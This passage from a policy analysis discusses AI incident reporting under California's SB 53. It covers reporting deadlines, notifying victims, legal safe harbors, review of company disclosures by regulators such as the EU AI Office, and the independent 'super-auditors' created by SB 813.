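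### Deadlines, legal protection and outside checks

A short deadline gives officials an early warning, but it may arrive while staff are still trying to stop the incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a quick report would interfere with that work, the company should first send a simple notice and provide the details later. This approach would suit the proposed 48-hour limit. It would also have helped Australia, because OpenAI could have notified the government about the Medicare portal before finishing its investigation.

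The company should also have to tell the victim. A report to Cal OES would not have reached the Australian government unless California passed it on. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of tracing agents to their developers, which would help victims who don't know whom to contact.

Legal protection is harder to design. The California attorney general cited OpenAI's own admissions when he sued the company, so other developers may now be more cautious about what they admit. Kolt and colleagues propose "safe harbors" that would protect companies from liability arising from reporting, and GovAI recommends piloting such arrangements.

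Legal protection for incident reports would benefit an AI developer more than a pilot. Investigators can often check a pilot's account against radar and recordings, but an AI company may hold nearly all the evidence about its own incident. If reporting an incident made that evidence unusable in court, a negligent company could escape responsibility by reporting promptly. A narrower rule would stop the state from using the report itself to penalise the company but still let investigators obtain the underlying logs. It would not protect companies that filed late, concealed facts or had deliberately ignored a danger.

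Someone also has to check what companies report. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. California officials would find this harder, because SB 53 does not expressly let Cal OES demand more detail. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It would also require developers to plan how to fix the failures, with follow-up to confirm they made the changes.

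Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up independent verification organisations to assess the safety of AI models. The California State Assembly describes them as "super-auditors" that can judge whether a model goes beyond minimum legal requirements, and records that technology trade associations opposed the bill. The auditors might not be independent if developers choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they will be invited back. One of the November recommendations is that California consider assigning auditors itself. Auditors would then have less need to please the companies, but state officials would have to know enough to choose good ones.
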